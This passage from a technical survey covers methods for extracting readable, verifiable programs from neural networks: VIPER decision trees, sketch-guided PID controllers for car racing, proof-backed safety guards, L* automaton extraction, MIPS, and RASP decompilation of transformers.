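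DAgger treats all disagreements alike, so a tree can spend most of its leaves copying the network in situations where the choice of action hardly matters. VIPER corrects this. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the fact that many trained networks come with Q-values. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy from then on. VIPER gives each state the weight

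w(s) = Q(s, network's action) − min over a of Q(s, a)

which is the loss from the worst possible action there. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. Suppose that with the pole upright, the two actions have Q-values of 200 and 199, and with the pole tipping over they have 180 and 20. The weights are 1 and 160, so the tree-learning program sees the second state 160 times as often.

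The full procedure is:

1. Play M games with the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label every state visited with the network's action and add it to the dataset.
3. Draw a new dataset from the old one, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART, a standard tree-learning program.
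5. After N rounds, return the tree that performed best.

Some networks produce only a probability for each action. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q, so it treats the states where the network is most confident as the critical ones.

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a corridor. The best policy walks to the left end and steps down to collect a reward of T. A program that always goes left differs from this policy on only a tiny share of steps, but it never steps down, so it earns nothing. A program that always goes right differs from the policy constantly, yet it collects a reward nearly as large at the other end. Plain agreement therefore ranks the always-left program above the always-right one, and the weighted error reverses that order.

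On the Atari game Pong, where the best possible score is 21, the weighting made the trees much smaller:

| Score | Nodes needed by VIPER | Nodes needed by DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Harder control problems still need large trees. For a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

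The corridor also shows that VIPER is designed to produce trees that play well rather than trees that match the network. The paper reports rewards but no figures for agreement. A VIPER tree is therefore a reasonable candidate to replace the network but a doubtful surrogate for it, since the two may differ wherever the stakes are low. The training reward determines which stakes count as low, so if it leaves out a hazard, the weights will not reflect that hazard either.

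### Three proofs about extracted trees

The proof for Atari Pong concerns robustness: how far the tree's inputs can shift from a given state before it might choose a different action. The original network plays from images, but the tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Solving one small linear program for each leaf with a different action gives the exact distance. For the 769-node tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states, and the safe distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues then trained a separate network on the same inputs and used Reluplex to check it at the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The tree is clearly easier to check, but the result covers only single decisions near five states and doesn't imply that the tree wins.

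*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* had no equations for Atari Pong, so it could not prove that the decision tree wins the game. It therefore used a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. A neural network learned to play this version, and VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes from the network. Both the network and the tree achieved the maximum score of 250.

To prove that the tree never loses, the team used the same kind of invariant as for the parity loop. The invariant is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen must return there within a fixed number of steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down and back. Because the tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, all 40 steps can be written as one formula for Z3, an SMT solver.

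Z3 found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The tree's perfect score had not exposed this fault. The original network handled that case correctly, so the extraction may well have introduced the error, though nobody knows whether the network has other faults. The team repaired the tree by adding one node at the top that picks a safer action in the problem region. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked, although that changes the game, not the program. After either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

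On the cart-pole task, for a cart moving to the right, a tree with one question and two leaves earned the maximum reward of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. The proof covers only starting states close to upright and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

The other cart-pole result is about stability, meaning that the system settles back to its goal after a small push. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It falls along every possible motion, so the system must end up at the goal. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because training rewarded only keeping the pole up. The team therefore extracted another three-node tree, this time from a conventional controller designed with the equations of motion. A solver found a Lyapunov function for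 it in 3.9 seconds, which proved stability for all states within 0.03 of the goal under a polynomial approximation of the physics. The paper's abstract lists this tree among its verified policies, but the proof doesn't cover anything a network learned.

### Searching for a program near the network

A tree with constant actions at its leaves is poorly suited to steering a car, which requires smooth changes in response to small errors. Engineers normally use PID controllers for such tasks. A PID controller adds the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by its own constant.

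Verma and colleagues built this knowledge into their search for driving policies. They wrote a sketch, which is a program with blanks. Theirs allows several PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them, and leaves open the constants, the sensors and the switching conditions. The search then fills in the blanks as follows:

1. The network drives a lap, and the search builds a pool of short programs that imitate it closely.
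2. Each program in the pool drives, and the one with the highest reward becomes the starting point.
3. The current program drives a lap, and the network labels the states it reached.
4. The search tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants, and keeps the one closest to the network.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes this as imitation through DAgger, which is nearly right. However, the reward determines where the search starts and when it stops, so the network only guides the search.

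The test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The program that the search found for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 available sensors, engine speed (RPM) and position across the track. With the notation simplified, it is:

```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_pos) < 0.001 else 0.40
error  = target - rpm
accel  = 3.97 * error
       + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
       + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm)
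```

The car aims for a slightly higher engine speed when it is almost exactly on the centre line. Lap times show what this simplicity costs and which parts of the method matter:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
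| Program trained only on the network's laps | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| Program found without the sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program is 13% slower than the network on the easy track and 45% slower on the hard one. Without labels for the program's own laps, the search never produced a program that could finish, a failure that Ross and colleagues' bound allows. The sketch was just as necessary, so someone who doesn't already know that PID control suits the task may get no program at all. The result also depended heavily on the starting program, which is why the method tests a pool of candidates before the search begins.

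The slower program drove more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks and missing sensor readings. On two tracks not used in training, the network trained on CG-Speedway-1 crashed after 1,608 and 1,902 metres, while the program finished both races. The programs and networks trained on Aalborg gave the same result on two other tracks. Verma and colleagues also blocked the engine-speed and track-position readings half of the time. On CG-Speedway-1, the network then crashed after 21 metres, while the program covered 1,976 metres, even though the program relies on those sensors most. These comparisons involve one network design on a handful of tracks, so they don't establish that programs transfer better in general.

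The proofs about the driving programs are weaker than those about the toy Pong tree. One shows that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Another shows that the command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but Verma and colleagues concede that this is of little use because the simulator limits commands to a much narrower range. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the road. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track.

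PROPEL, a successor that Verma published with three colleagues in 2019, also lets the program influence the network. It adds a neural correction to the current program and trains the combination to maximise reward. It then trains a new program to imitate the result, and repeats both steps. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of iteration as a way to stabilise neural training. The iteration should also reduce a weakness of the TORCS method, which may start from a network whose driving style no program in the sketch can reproduce.

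### Proving the program safe and using it as a guard

In the work on trees and driving programs, the proof comes after the search for a program. If the proof fails, someone has to repair the program by hand, as happened with toy Pong. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) makes the proof part of the search, then uses the verified program to guard the network.

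Their running example is a pendulum balancing upside down, with angle η and angular speed ω. The sketch is as simple as possible: the action is θ₁η + θ₂ω, with two unknown constants. The search nudges the constants in a random direction and then in the opposite one, simulates both versions, and moves towards the one that better matches the network. States in which the pendulum has fallen carry a large penalty. For the pendulum, this gave

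action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

If the pendulum leans to the right and is still moving right, the rule pushes hard to the left.

To prove the rule safe for runs of any length, the tool looks for a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

- E is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- E is at most 0 in every allowed starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the rule is in control.

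Such a function makes "E is at most 0" an invariant. E starts at or below 0 and can't rise above it during a run, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. The tool assumes that E is a polynomial of limited degree, usually 4, and uses a solver to find the coefficients. A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients.

A single linear rule often can't be proved safe from every starting state. The tool therefore builds up a program with several rules:

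1. Pick a starting state that no verified region covers yet.
2. Fit a linear rule to the network for starting states in a box around it, which at first takes in the whole starting region.
3. Look for an invariant. If there is none, halve the size of the box and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise store the rule with its verified region, and return to step 1 until the regions cover every starting state.

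For an oscillator with position x and speed y, the first rule was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its region did not include the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. That state led to a second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two regions together covered every starting state. The finished program checks which region the current state is in and applies the matching rule.

Since the proof covers only the program, Zhu and colleagues let the network control the system and use the program as a guard. At each step, the guard predicts the next state from the network's proposed action and the equations of motion. If that state is inside the verified region, the guard allows the network's action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep the system inside the region.

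The tests covered 15 control systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for each. In seven of them the network never failed and the guard never had to act. The table shows six of the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

| System | Failures of the network alone | Interventions by the guard | Extra running time | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
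|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| 18-variable oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guard prevented every failure. The program alone would also have been safe, but it settled more slowly in all 15 systems and took nearly three times as long in cart-pole. This is a good reason to guard the network rather than replace it when a crude program is enough for safety but not for performance.

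As with any guard, the proof holds whether or not the program resembles the network. The network is useful mainly for finding the program. When the team required pendulum actions to stay between −1 and 1, training a linear rule directly by reward failed despite much tuning, but imitating a network quickly produced a rule that worked.

Frequent interventions are a sign of a poor guard. The guard for the large oscillator intervened 93,703 times, in just under 2% of all decisions, and about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for unsafe states. When the network enters many such states, the penalty leads the search to a program that is more cautious and resembles the network less. In the platoon, every intervention was needed. The network often repeated its unsafe action one step later, so the guard had to intervene several times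 to bring the cars back to states the network could handle.

These counts vary a lot with the set-up. A second experiment in the same paper, also with degree-4 polynomials, had 40,542 interventions for the pendulum and 128,851 for the self-driving car, hundreds of times more than the first. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The claim that guards rarely interfere therefore holds for only some of these tests.

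The search for an invariant can also fail, and the loop that halves the box may never finish. With polynomials of degree 2, the tool found no invariant for the pendulum in two hours, and with degree 8 it found none for the platoon. Such a failure doesn't show that the program is unsafe, because a different kind of function might have worked.

A faulty model of the physics would be more dangerous, because the proof would not reveal it. The guard uses equations of motion, calculated in steps of a hundredth of a second, to decide what is safe. The method can allow for disturbances, but only within limits that someone has to estimate. When the team made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, they built a new guard from new equations. This took 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 to train one of the networks. The new guard intervened 8,748 times and prevented all 77 failures. An operator who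 didn't notice the added weight would be relying on a proof that no longer applied.

### Training a model to write the policy

All these methods start a new search for every controller. Two projects from 2026 instead train a small transformer to write policy programs, so most of the work happens once, in advance.

Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, use Karel, a teaching language in which short programs move a robot around a grid. They trained a transformer on 50,000 Karel programs, and it builds new ones a piece at a time, aiming for a high reward. They compared it with LEAPS, a 2021 search method, on six tasks. The transformer scored higher on four, the same on one and lower on one. It tried between 28 and 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. The scores average only ten starting positions,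 and LEAPS's results varied widely on some tasks, so the evidence is stronger for the reduction in search than for any gain in quality. Because the method doesn't copy a network, it is an alternative to extraction for anyone who needs a readable policy and doesn't already have a neural one.

Wang and colleagues train a transformer to write formulas that imitate neural networks. The networks control simulated animals that wander over a grid, eat grass and reproduce. Each network has 300 weights and maps 11 readings, such as the amount of grass in each direction, to one of five actions. To train the transformer, the team generated 450,100 random formulas and recorded what each one did on random readings. The transformer learned to infer a formula from 64 such records. Given the records of an evolved network, it writes a formula in 0.63 seconds, or in about 4 seconds with a wider search. On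 243 networks, its formulas matched the networks better on average than those of a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate formulas, even when the genetic algorithm had 45 minutes per network.

One of the formulas is argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age). The animal moves in whichever of the three directions has the most grass, but if its age, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds all three amounts, it moves down. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test inputs. The network's most common action made up only 27% of the total, so a formula that always chose the same action would have scored much lower.

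The team also tried having each animal retrain its network on its own formula or another animal's. In a small world where the only permitted formula was "go to the most grass", the animals lived longer. With the full language and a larger world, the effect disappeared.

Wang and colleagues tested the formulas on random inputs, which is a weakness. Each reading was equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, whereas the readings in an animal's life depend on where it has been and what it has eaten. A formula could match the network on 99% of random inputs and still disagree often in the states the animal visits, and an animal controlled by the formula would visit different states from one controlled by the network. Since they have the simulator, they could let each formula control an animal and query the network in the states it reaches, as DAgger does. They also prove nothing about the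 formulas.

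## Turning a recurrent network into a program

Most of the controllers discussed so far choose each action from the current readings alone. A recurrent network has a memory, so a program that copies it needs one too. Researchers first extracted finite state machines from such networks. In 2024, MIPS produced short Python loops instead.

### Learning a state machine from queries

Suppose a network reads strings and accepts or rejects each one, and we want a finite state machine that accepts the same strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, do this with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs a teacher that can answer two kinds of query:

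- A membership query supplies one string. The teacher reports whether the target accepts it.
- An equivalence query supplies a whole machine. The teacher either confirms that it matches the target or returns a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

Suppose the target accepts a string of bits when the number of 1s leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. L\* starts with the empty string and extends it one bit at a time:

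| String | Accepted? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | first state |
| 0 | no | looks like the first state |
| 1 | yes | second state |
| 10 | yes | looks like the second state |
| 11 | no | looks like the first state |

The table so far distinguishes only two states, so L\* proposes a two-state machine, the parity loop. The teacher returns the counterexample 111, which the parity loop accepts and the target rejects. L\* then takes an ending from the counterexample, such as a single 1, and retests every string in the table with that ending added. The empty string becomes 1, which the target accepts, while 11 becomes 111, which it rejects. The empty string and 11 must therefore lead to different states, and the next proposal has three states and is correct. If the teacher always answers correctly, L\* ends with the smallest machine that matches the target exactly.

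A trained network can easily act as the teacher for membership queries, since running it on a string gives the answer. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second machine. To build it, they divide the space of the network's hidden states into regions, treat each region as one state, and record which region the network moves to after each symbol. They then explore this machine and L\*'s proposal in parallel, and run the network on any string where the two disagree. If L\*'s proposal is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the region machine is wrong, they split one of its regions and restart the comparison.

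Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final machine is there because actual inputs require it. But agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network. In the made-up parity network from earlier, each 1 multiplies a hidden number h by −0.99. Splitting its hidden states into positive and negative gives a two-state machine identical to the parity loop. The comparison would end without trying the string of 230 ones on which the network fails.

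The method works well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on seven standard test languages and recovered the correct machine for each in under 2 seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated machines with 5 or 10 states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, 36 extractions recovered exactly the machine that had generated the training data. In one of the others, the comparison accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. A method from 1996 divides the range of each hidden number into equal intervals, which gives 2^50 possible regions even for the smallest of these networks. It often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

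### Errors that perfect test scores missed

The counterexamples turned out to be useful in themselves. Weiss and colleagues trained several networks to 100% accuracy on both training and test data, and the search soon found strings that these networks wrongly accepted:

| What the network should accept | Training / test examples | Wrongly accepted | Fault | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 / 2,000 | `25.net` | no @ sign | 1.6 s |
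| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 20,000 / 2,000 | `aca11` | no 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 85.4 s |
| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 / 2,000 | `[0,F` | no closing bracket | 8.4 s |

In the digits task, L\* proposed the intended machine after 9.5 seconds. A method that aimed only for task accuracy would have stopped there, with a perfect program. L\* continued because its target was the network's behaviour, which turned out to differ from that machine's. After 400 seconds, its proposed machine had 118 states and agreed with the network on all the training data and over 99.9% of random strings, but the search still hadn't finished.

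The email network was harder to describe. L\* reached a machine with 134 states that agreed with the network on the training data at a rate close to chance. For verification, the method therefore yields a small machine when the network has learned something simple, and otherwise a list of the network's mistakes. Random testing is a poor substitute for the search. In 400 seconds on the email network, it found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

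No finite state machine can match brackets to unlimited depth, so when L\* was run on networks trained on balanced brackets, each counterexample made it propose a machine that went one level deeper. The search reached depth 8 before time ran out, compared with depth 2 or 3 when the counterexamples came from random strings. It also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, even though that network had correctly classified every one of its 44,000-plus training examples.

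### From hidden states to Python

A state machine is also a clumsy way to describe arithmetic. A running total of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99 can take 991 values, so a state machine needs at least 991 states to track it, while a program can do it with the line `total = total + x`. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) designed MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) to find such lines. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts carry out its computation.

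MIPS doesn't start from a network that someone already uses. It starts from a task, given as examples, and trains its own networks of the form

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i),  y_i = g(h_i)

where x_i is the input at step i, h_i the hidden state and y_i the output. The functions f and g are small layered networks. Five numbers fix the size of the whole: how many numbers the hidden state holds, and the width and depth of f and of g. The allowed ranges give about 75 million combinations. MIPS ranks them from simplest to most complex, giving the most weight to keeping g and f shallow, and trains five networks from different random starting weights at each size it tries. It moves up the ranking until one network gets every example in a test batch right, then searches back down for a smaller size that also works. A single hidden number was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, and the largest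 network needed 81.

Even a tiny network can be hard to read, because training can store the same quantity in many equivalent ways. A network that keeps a running total could store h and add x at each step. It could also store 3h, add 3x, and divide by 3 at the output. Both versions give the same answers. With several hidden numbers, any invertible matrix A can scramble the hidden state in this way, provided that the rest of the network undoes the scrambling. If the update is h' = Wh + Vx + b, replacing W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV and b with Ab, and undoing A at the output, leaves the behaviour unchanged. MIPS uses this freedom to look for the most readable version, in five steps that its designers call normalisers:

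| Normaliser | What it does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in every direction | Keeps the next step numerically stable |
| Jordan normal form | Picks coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible | Simplifies the update rule |
| Toeplitz | Uses the remaining freedom in the coordinates | Lets the input enter in fewer places |
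| De-bias | Moves constants that the next update would ignore into the output function | Removes needless offsets |
| Quantisation | Rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number | Gives whole-number coefficients |

The first three only change coordinates. Quantisation changes the weights themselves, so it can slightly alter what the network computes.

The task of adding up the last five inputs shows how much this can help. Without the normalisers, MIPS produced a correct program with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, the core of the program was:

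```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
```

The output is the sum of the five updated variables. Each variable passes its value to the next, so the program always holds the last five inputs.

### Reading whole numbers off a lattice

MIPS next runs the network on the training data, collects the hidden states and looks for a pattern in them. If the network is counting or adding, the states may lie on a lattice, a regular grid of points that stand for whole numbers. Suppose a network has one hidden number and it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The largest number that divides all of them evenly is 1.5, so that is the spacing. Subtracting one spacing from 1.7 leaves an offset of 0.2, and every value fits

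h = 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4, 5

The value for k = 3 would be 4.7, which never occurred in the data, but a formula in k covers it. The numbering is partly arbitrary, since k = 0, 1, 3, 4 with an offset of 1.7 fits equally well. This is probably why some of the programs contain odd constants. For example, the program that computes a running total starts its variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and returns 884 minus the variable.

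Real hidden states are noisy. With gaps of 1.5 and 3.01, exact division would leave a remainder of 0.01, which would make the spacing look much finer than it is. MIPS therefore treats remainders below some threshold as zero. It tries a range of thresholds and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, counting both the size of the whole numbers and the remaining error. When hidden states contain several numbers, it applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the lattice's cells. When the update rule is linear, it can get the lattice's directions directly from the weights.

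If the hidden states instead form 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, MIPS interprets them as one, two or three bits. It tries every way of matching clusters to bit combinations and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters allow 24 assignments, eight allow 40,320, and sixteen would allow about 2 × 10^13.

Once the hidden states have labels, lookup tables fully describe f and g for the states that occurred. MIPS then looks for a formula that reproduces each table. For bits, it can always write out the cases in which the answer is 1, joined by "or". If only the number of 1s among the inputs matters, it also tries a formula based on that number and keeps the shorter of the two. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from a few operations, such as addition, absolute value and remainder.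 A template adds the loop and the list of outputs. If the search finds no formula, MIPS inserts a dummy one, so the program still runs but gives wrong answers.

A correct program can still be longer than necessary. For the logical AND of two bits, MIPS produced a program with two bits of memory and an update with six cases joined by "or", although the task needs no memory and `c and d` would be enough.

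### The extracted adder and its proof

To add two binary numbers, the network receives one bit from each number at every step, starting with the lowest, and must output one bit of the sum. The smallest network that MIPS found for this task has a hidden state of two numbers. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, the points formed four tight clusters, as two bits would produce. One bit was the output and the other was the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column adds up to 2 or more.

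With four clusters and four possible pairs of input bits, the lookup table has 16 rows. The previous output bit never affects the next state, so only the carry b and the input bits c and d matter, and only through their sum:

| b + c + d | Output bit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The program that MIPS wrote is equivalent to this one, which uses clearer names and drops a few redundant variables:

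```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    total = []
    for column in range(10):
        total.append(first[column] ^ second[column] ^ carry)
        carry = int(first[column] + second[column] + carry > 1)
    return total
```

The symbol `^` is XOR. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their lowest three bits, starting with the lowest, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first column gives 0 and a carry, the second gives 0 and another carry, and the third gives 1. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. This method is called a ripple-carry adder. The network learned it from examples, and nobody supplied it to MIPS as code.

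Every step before the proof ran automatically. For the proof, Michaud and colleagues translated the Python program into Dafny by hand and wrote the conditions and invariants for Dafny to check. The main property is that the program's output equals the sum that Dafny's built-in arithmetic gives for 10-bit numbers. Both the program and the built-in arithmetic drop the final carry, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0.

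The Dafny code requires both lists to have exactly ten bits, although Michaud and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the adder works for any binary numbers. There are only 2^20 (about a million) pairs of such lists, so an ordinary computer could establish the same result in seconds by running the program on all of them. The proof does go well beyond the test of the network, which used batches of 65,536 examples that each covered at most a sixteenth of the pairs.

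A proof for every length needs only a small change to the program, replacing `range(10)` with the length of the lists, and a suitable invariant. After k steps, let S and T be the numbers formed by the first k bits of each input, and let Y be the number formed by the outputs so far. The invariant is

S + T = Y + b · 2^k

At the start, all the terms are 0. Let a′ be the output bit at the next step and b′ the carry it leaves. The table shows that b + c + d = a′ + 2b′. The new bits add (c + d) · 2^k to the left side, which becomes

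Y + (b + c + d) · 2^k = (Y + a′ · 2^k) + b′ · 2^(k+1)

The first bracket is the new Y, so the invariant also holds after k + 1 steps. Checking the eight combinations of b, c and d therefore covers numbers of any length.

This argument applies only to the program, so the network might still fail on long numbers. The −0.99 parity network shows how that could happen. On strings of ten bits, h stays between 0.90 and 1 or between −0.99 and −0.91. MIPS would probably find two clusters, represent them as one bit and produce the correct parity loop. That loop would compute parity better than the network does, but it would hide the network's failure at 230 ones. Rounding hidden states to clean values makes the program easy to verify, but it can also remove the errors that a safety analyst wants to find.

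### What the benchmark measures

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of bits or whole numbers into a new list. A task counted as solved if the program got 100% of the answers right. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, at the time OpenAI's latest model:

| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Solved by both | 19 |
| Solved by MIPS alone | 13 |
| Solved by GPT-4 Turbo alone | 11 |
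| Solved by neither | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Michaud and colleagues wrote the task list themselves and dropped every task on which their networks failed to reach 100% accuracy. MIPS's success rate therefore covers only networks that had already learned their task, which matters when comparing it with results from other studies.

The total also hides large differences between kinds of task. Michaud, Liao and colleagues' journal version, also titled *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), lists which part of MIPS should handle each one:

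| Kind of formula needed | Tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 |
| Formula on bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other whole-number formula | 27 | 5 |
| None that MIPS could be expected to find | 2 | 0 |

More than half of MIPS's successes were on linear tasks, many of them close variants of each other, such as "the number two steps back" and "the number three steps back". It succeeded on less than a fifth of the tasks in the largest group, where it had to search for a nonlinear formula.

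The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo was uneven in the other direction. The language model was given two lists of ten elements per task and three attempts, while MIPS trained each network for at least 10,000 steps of 4,096 examples each, or about 41 million examples counting any repeats. Some of the language model's results look like luck, since it solved the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but failed on the sum of the last two and the last three. Michaud and colleagues claim only that the two approaches complement each other, since a language model can write many programs far outside this benchmark.

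The comparison is out of date, as much stronger language models have replaced GPT-4 Turbo. The nearest recent evidence comes from CodeARC, a benchmark in which a model has to recover a hidden Python function from examples and can request more outputs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, cite a 2025 study in which language-model agents working this way had limited success. In their own method, the language model proposes many programs, and the method then requests the output that should best distinguish them. This raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. CodeARC's functions differ from the 62 list tasks, so these results don't show how many of those tasks a current model would solve.

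### Why extraction fails

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure, one of which is noise in the lookup table. In the task |current| − |previous|, the hidden states lay close to a lattice, but MIPS assigned the wrong whole number to a few of them. A person could ignore those entries and see the formula, but MIPS requires a formula that fits every entry it checks, so a few errors made it fail. Michaud and colleagues say that training on a smaller range of numbers might help, and they report that many of the failures were near misses.

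The other cause is a continuous hidden state. In three of the tasks, the output is the number that has appeared most often so far, chosen from 0 and 1, from 0 to 2, or from 0 to 3. A programmer would keep a count for each number, but the networks used continuous quantities, and MIPS failed on all three. For example, if a network stored the share of 1s seen so far, that share could be 1/2, 2/3, 3/7 and so on over ten steps, and the largest grid spacing that fits every possible value is 1/2,520. With a grid that fine, noise of the usual size would make the whole numbers assigned to its points meaningless.

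Some other failures probably have simpler explanations. MIPS found the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. Storing four bits takes 16 clusters, which can be labelled in 2 × 10^13 ways, too many to try. MIPS also failed on the largest number seen so far, although a network with one hidden number had learned the task. The usual formula for the larger of a and b using absolute values, (a + b + |a − b|) / 2, has more than six symbols and uses division, which the search doesn't include.

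MIPS can fail to extract a program from a network even when a short one exists. It solved addition modulo 3 with the single update `(b+a)%3`. Changing the 3 to another number would solve addition modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, yet MIPS failed on all five. The network for modulo 3 had one hidden number, while the one for modulo 8 had 67. Extraction from weights depends on how the particular network stores its information, as well as on how simple the task is.

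Michaud and colleagues suggest adding floating-point variables to handle continuous states. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) report an extraction method that handles continuous intermediate values and performs about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks both were tested on. However, their method requires a transformer designed for the purpose.

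## Recovering a program from a transformer trained on one task

A loop with a few variables can describe a recurrent network well but is awkward for describing a transformer's look-ups. The usual language for transformers is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, after their work on state machines.

### Three operations on a short string

RASP has three central operations. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. `aggregate` collects values from the marked positions. Element-wise operations compute something at each position separately, from values already stored there. This program uses all three to find letters that repeat the letter before them:

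```
before = select(positions, positions, k == q - 1)
letter = aggregate(before, tokens)
repeat = (letter == tokens)
```

Here q is the position that needs information and k is a position that could supply it. On the string "abba", the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | a |
| Position marked by `select` | none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Letter collected by `aggregate` | none | a | b | b |
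| Same as own letter? | no | no | yes | no |

When `select` marks several positions, `aggregate` averages the values there. If `select` marks all four positions, and the value is 1 for every b and 0 for every a, the average is 0.5, the share of b's in the string.

In a transformer, attention heads implement `select` and `aggregate`, while feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, implement the element-wise operations. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Extraction is the reverse process, recovering a program from the weights. Several projects have recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks, which were built from such programs, but a network trained in the usual way may not contain one.

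Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones, which is called length generalisation. If this happens because the network has learned the short program, it should be possible to extract that program from the network.

### Translating an ordinary transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried this on small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. They translated each network into a dialect of RASP called Decompiled RASP (D-RASP). In D-RASP, `select` gives every pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, as attention does in a transformer.

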